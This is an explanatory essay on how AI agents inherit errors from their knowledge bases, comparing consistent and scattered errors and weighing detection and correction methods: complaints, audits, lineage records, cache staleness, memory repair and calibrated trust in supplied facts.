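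In practice, much of the lineage may be missing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that condensing many records into a summary destroys the links that a correction would need to follow. Schnoes and colleagues found the same obstacle in protein databases, where people reused labels without naming the source. Pop and colleagues therefore argue that databases should mark a label as computed and also record which data it was computed from.

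Without those records, the shop would have to look for the copies by their wording. A search for "30 days" would find the summary but miss the note about lamps, which gives the limit as "within a month".

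## Is a consistent error easier to find and fix than a scattered one?

A consistent error is often harder to find than a scattered one, but it is easier to fix once found. Consistency therefore helps most when the people who run the agent soon learn that an answer is wrong and few copies of the mistake exist by then.

### The case for consistency

Suppose two agents each answer 500 questions a day, spread evenly over 20 subjects. The first has a 10% chance of getting any question wrong, whatever the subject. The second has wrong entries for two subjects, so it is always wrong on those and always right on the other 18. Both give about 50 wrong answers a day.

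If a customer complains about the second agent, an employee who repeats the question will get the same wrong answer. With the first agent, an employee who asks five times has only a 41% chance of seeing the mistake, and may otherwise decide that the customer misread something. Complaints about the second agent also concern the same two subjects, which makes a pattern easy to spot. Correcting one entry then permanently removes 25 wrong answers a day. In the system described in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), each refresh of the knowledge base directs every search to the newest snapshot of the documents, so a corrected article replaces the old one for all users at once.

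Rabanser and colleagues call a fixed set of failures "far more manageable" than unpredictable ones. They borrow the principle from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. A consistent error is also easier to find. Testing a question once against a reliable answer key will always expose a consistent error on it, but has only a 10% chance of exposing the first agent's error.

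This is a good argument, but it assumes someone has already learned the truth. Voting over five independent runs would remove most of the first agent's scattered errors without that knowledge, raising its accuracy from 90% to over 99%. It wouldn't help the second agent, because correcting its errors takes information from outside the knowledge base.

### Who will notice?

Disagreement between runs is the usual warning sign of an error, and a consistent error doesn't produce any. Other signs also become weaker. Tan and colleagues also asked a model whether its own answer was true, and this method had an AUROC of 0.67–0.85 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.53–0.75 for errors that didn't.

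The shop may have to rely on complaints. If each customer who gets a wrong answer has a probability *r* of complaining, the first complaint comes after 1/*r* wrong answers on average, however many customers there are. The shop then needs *d* days to correct the entry, during which *n* more customers a day get the wrong answer. In total,

*wrong answers before the correction ≈ 1/r + n × d*

If *r* is 2%, 25 customers are affected each day and the correction takes three days, the total is 125 wrong answers. But *r* depends on who loses from the mistake. Customers who get 30 days instead of 14 have no reason to complain, so the shop's mistake could last for years. If the page had wrongly listed 7 days, customers who were refused a refund would soon have told the shop.

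A human reviewer won't necessarily catch an error that comes from the knowledge base. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to be as reliable if a person approves its output before it takes effect. That works for odd or erratic answers, but if the policy page wrongly says "30 days", an employee who checks a draft reply against it will approve the error.

Instruction files for coding agents suggest that some knowledge bases get little attention. Xu and Wu cite a count from 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after being added. Many of those files may still be correct, but an instruction file in OpenAI's Codex CLI repository contained, for 24 days, an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites evidence that such files keep growing because people rarely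 delete old instructions.

### Does correcting the entry correct the answers?

Someone who notices a wrong answer still has to trace it to an entry. This is easy for the refund limit, which appears on one page, and harder when an answer draws on several documents. *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts data from clinical trial reports, keeps a record for this purpose. Its agents follow shared notes on how to interpret the data, and every run stores a fingerprint of the notes it used. If a note turns out to be wrong, reviewers can find the values extracted under it.

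The wrong answer may also exist outside the entry. To save time, some systems store an agent's answers and reuse them for similar questions. A stored answer of "30 days" would remain after the policy page was corrected. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) treats a stored answer as stale if any page it was based on has changed, and reuses the answer only when it estimates that the chance of staleness is small.

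Conclusions that an agent has worked out from several entries are harder still, because deleting them isn't enough. The agent has to work them out again. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, separated the two steps. One of their examples is an assistant that stores a list of a person's "important contacts", defined as people with a certain number of recent one-off meetings. The person then changes the definition. Let *m* be the share of changed items that the assistant fails to notice, *r* the share it gets right after working them out again, and *a* the share it answers correctly anyway among those it missed. Then

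*accuracy after the change = (1 − m)r + ma*

A memory that detected nearly every change and used a small Qwen model to recalculate the values got 6.7% of the affected items right, compared with 7.5% for a memory that never detected the new definition. Detection brought no benefit because the repair was so poor. None of the four small open models correctly repaired more than 25% of the changed values of this kind, while exact calculation got at least 91% right. Having the model write a program to do the calculation closed most of the gap. Claude models came close to exact calculation when given every relevant record, so repair may be less of a problem for the strongest models.

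Tracking what each conclusion depends on is also difficult. When Xu and colleagues tracked only the records that the model had cited, the memory detected every changed definition but missed new records that became relevant later. When they tracked every change to a source, such as the whole calendar, the memory discarded more than 99% of the conclusions that were still correct.

A safer approach is to withdraw all items that depend on the corrected entry before trying to repair them. Zhao and colleagues measured the resulting losses. After a correction, only 45% of the items that their system could try to rebuild passed its checks and returned to use on one benchmark, and 33% on another. Attempting every possible repair raised these figures only to 49% and 36%. The agents no longer used the old mistake, but they also lost many saved summaries and procedures.

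Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep the affected memories but mark them as needing a check. The idea goes back to truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979. These record the reasons for each belief so software can withdraw it when a reason fails. On 300 test questions, switching off the step that follows the links raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers supplied the links by hand, which a real business would find the hardest part.

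Some effects cannot be undone. The MemTX system of Li and colleagues reverses an agent's actions where it can and logs the rest as irreversible, which would at least give the shop a list of the refunds it should not have paid. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 683 papers, concludes that evidence on repairing what derives from a bad entry "remains sparse". *Always-On Agents* reports that rollback was the rarest capability among the 435 works it surveyed.

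### When is each kind of error less harmful?

Consistent errors do less harm when feedback is fast and each mistake is easy to recover from. The coding agents with an outdated test command usually found the right folder within a couple of calls, and one edit to the file would have fixed the problem for everyone. If they had instead looked in a random wrong folder now and then, the problem would have been harder to fix.

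Scattered errors are preferable when feedback is slow. Suppose a pharmacist uses an agent to look up doses, and the effects of a wrong dose take months to appear. If the agent's wrong answers vary, a pharmacist who asks twice will sometimes get two different doses and know to check. But if the agent copies a wrong entry, every affected patient gets the same wrong dose until the effects appear. High stakes make this worse, unless someone checks the entries against an outside source before the agent starts work. Consistency then helps, because the checker can find the errors once and be fairly sure no others will appear at random.

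When a service has more readers, the first complaint comes sooner, but each day of delay in fixing the error after that does more harm. A popular service should therefore be able to stop its agent from answering questions on one subject while somebody looks for the cause.

### Auditing a sample of entries

In an audit, someone compares entries with an outside source whether or not anyone has complained. If the shop has 100 pages and checks 10 at random each month, it has a 10% chance of checking a particular wrong page in any given month, so it will take ten months on average to find the error. If it checks the pages in rotation instead, it will reach every page within ten months. Either way, the shop should check the pages that answer the most common questions more often.

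Checking a sample is a better way to estimate how many entries are wrong than to find them all. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen statements are wrong, the error rate is about 10%, give or take 6 percentage points. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) explains how to reduce the work by choosing groups of related statements and checking a few from each, since related statements are easier to check together than the same number of unrelated ones.

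Reviewers who start with entries that are likely to be wrong and that many answers use may correct errors without repairing any facts, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* They studied sets of linked facts that language models had extracted from documents. A fact could be wrong because of a shared item, such as a misidentified person, or because of the stated relationship. Suppose a reviewer can check only one of two shared items, each used in one fact. The first has a 60% chance of being wrong, but whenever it is, its fact also contains a second mistake. The second has a 40% chance of being wrong, and when it is, it is the only mistake in its fact. A reviewer who picks the item more likely to be wrong will check the first, but correcting it would leave its fact wrong, while correcting the second would repair its fact.

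In simulated audits, the rule left 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points more of the errors in place than a plan that accounted for whether each correction would fully repair a fact. Even a simple version of that plan, which multiplied the separate probabilities that the fact's other parts were correct, avoided the loss. The simulated reviewers never made mistakes, and about half or more of the extracted facts were initially wrong, so the gain could be quite different in a well-kept knowledge base. No one seems to have measured how much such audits improve an agent's answers.

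### Comparing answers with and without the knowledge base

An easier way to choose what to check is to ask each question closed-book as well, and have a person review the questions on which the two answers differ. In the earlier example with 200 questions, 30 had wrong entries and the agent was right 70% of the time closed-book. Suppose the agent repeats the entry when it has the knowledge base. The two answers then differ on 51 of the 170 questions with right entries and at least 21 of the 30 with wrong entries, or all 30 if the agent's own mistakes never match the knowledge base's. The manager would review 72 to 81 questions and find 21 to 30 wrong entries, whereas a random sample of 72 questions would contain about 11.

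Software can't do the manager's part by measuring how strongly the two answers conflict, because the strength of the conflict doesn't show which answer is right. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested a measure of how far a passage changes a model's probabilities for the next word. When the passage was wrong, this measure averaged 0.375 on questions a Llama model could answer alone and 0.367 on questions it couldn't. One existing method gives the passage more weight as the conflict grows. On questions the model could answer alone, wrong passages led to wrong answers 70% of the time with this method and 20% without it.

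The comparison works poorly for the shop's private policies. The model wasn't trained on them, so its closed-book answers will differ from most of the correct entries, and the manager will have to review nearly everything. Its answer about refunds might well also match the mistake on the page, because 30 days is a common limit.

### A second source with a different lineage

A second source can expose a mistake only if it isn't a copy of the first. For the refund limit, the shop could compare the policy page with the settings in its payment software, as long as nobody copied those settings from the page.

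*EviSearch* uses two agents to read the same publication. One receives the whole document, including the figures, and the other receives only the text of pages selected by a search. When their values differ, a person reviews them. This should catch many misreadings, but a misprint in the publication would mislead both agents because they rely on the same source.

A different model can provide a partly independent check on public facts. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict errors from a model's internal activity, then added a second classifier that used the activity of another model processing the same answer. On stable errors, this raised the AUROC from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 on a set of questions the classifiers hadn't trained on. These were closed-book errors, and the second model presumably helps because it learned different things in training, but that training didn't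 include private facts such as the shop's refund limit.

### Expiry dates and automatic checks

An expiry date prompts someone to check an entry even if nobody suspects it is wrong. But a single period would suit the whole knowledge base poorly, because facts go out of date at very different rates. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) estimates a shelf life for each kind of fact from how often earlier values changed. In its medical example, a blood pressure reading lasts 4 days, a course of treatment 98 days and a genetic test result 3,847 days. *NuggetIndex* (2026) adds that a document's date isn't enough, because old documents can contain facts that are still true and new ones can describe the past. The shop would need a date for the refund limit itself, not just for the page.

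Other checks look for a change that should have led to an update. Vasilopoulos's script for the simulation project does this with a list of which document covers which code files, and warns the agent at the start of each session. *ContextCov* (2026) goes further and turns written instructions into checks that block an agent's action. If a rule is outdated, it blocks correct work, and a developer has to decide whether the rule or the action is wrong. This interrupts the work but makes the outdated rule hard to ignore.

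Such checks need something to compare the entry with. Code changes leave a record, but the shop may have shortened its refund limit in a meeting that left none. A check that relies on the knowledge base alone can be barely better than guessing. In *Less but Sufficient* (2026), a check on linked facts scored 0.52–0.53 for separating naturally occurring errors from true facts in the paper's denser collections, where guessing would score 0.5. There also seem to be no direct measurements of how much expiry dates or drift warnings reduce inherited errors.

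### How much should an agent distrust its knowledge base?

The remaining option is to make the agent more sceptical. That helps with wrong entries but leads the agent to reject some right ones, as the "Verify" instruction did. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) tested a step in which a model had to cite evidence for a draft answer or revise it. The step corrected 3 of the 12 wrong answers it could have fixed, but it also made 11 of 58 correct answers wrong. At those rates, which come from small samples, the step would raise accuracy only if more than 43% of the drafts were wrong.

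Greater caution can also mean refusing to answer. In *I Don't Know* (2026), a more cautious system cut confident answers from 19 to 6 out of 30 when the documents were incomplete, and from 22 to 12 when they contained the necessary information.

Pham Van and Tran explain why no fixed level of trust works everywhere. They scored models by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, counting refusals as zero. If π is the share of entries that are right, a method's average score is π times its score with right entries plus (1 − π) times its score with wrong ones, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

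With a Qwen model, methods that mostly followed the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Two methods that relied on the model's memory avoided most of that loss, but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right. Without the knowledge base, the model was right about as often as it was wrong and scored about −1. A method that scored 70 with right facts and −65 with wrong ones would therefore beat the model alone only if more than 47% of the entries were right.

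Their solution is to let the user set π. The model first writes down what it knows about the supplied facts, and a small classifier then estimates the probability that each possible answer is right. The software adjusts the odds of any answer that comes from the knowledge base:

*new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]*

where π₀ is the share of right entries in the classifier's training data, 25% in this case. If the classifier gives "30 days" even odds and the user sets π to 90%, the new odds are 27 to 1. The agent gives the most probable answer if its probability is above 50%, and otherwise refuses. An audit of a random sample would supply a reasonable value for π.

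On their own benchmark, where a quarter of the contexts were right, the system scored 45 with the Qwen model, compared with 29 for the best existing method. The advantage disappeared when nearly all the entries were right, because following them was already the best policy. It also depended on the model's own knowledge. On housing law questions that the model mostly couldn't answer, the system scored 2 with π at 25%, while the same model scored 11 by just reading the documents. Raising π to 99% brought the system's score up to 9. The shop's refund limit is a similar case.
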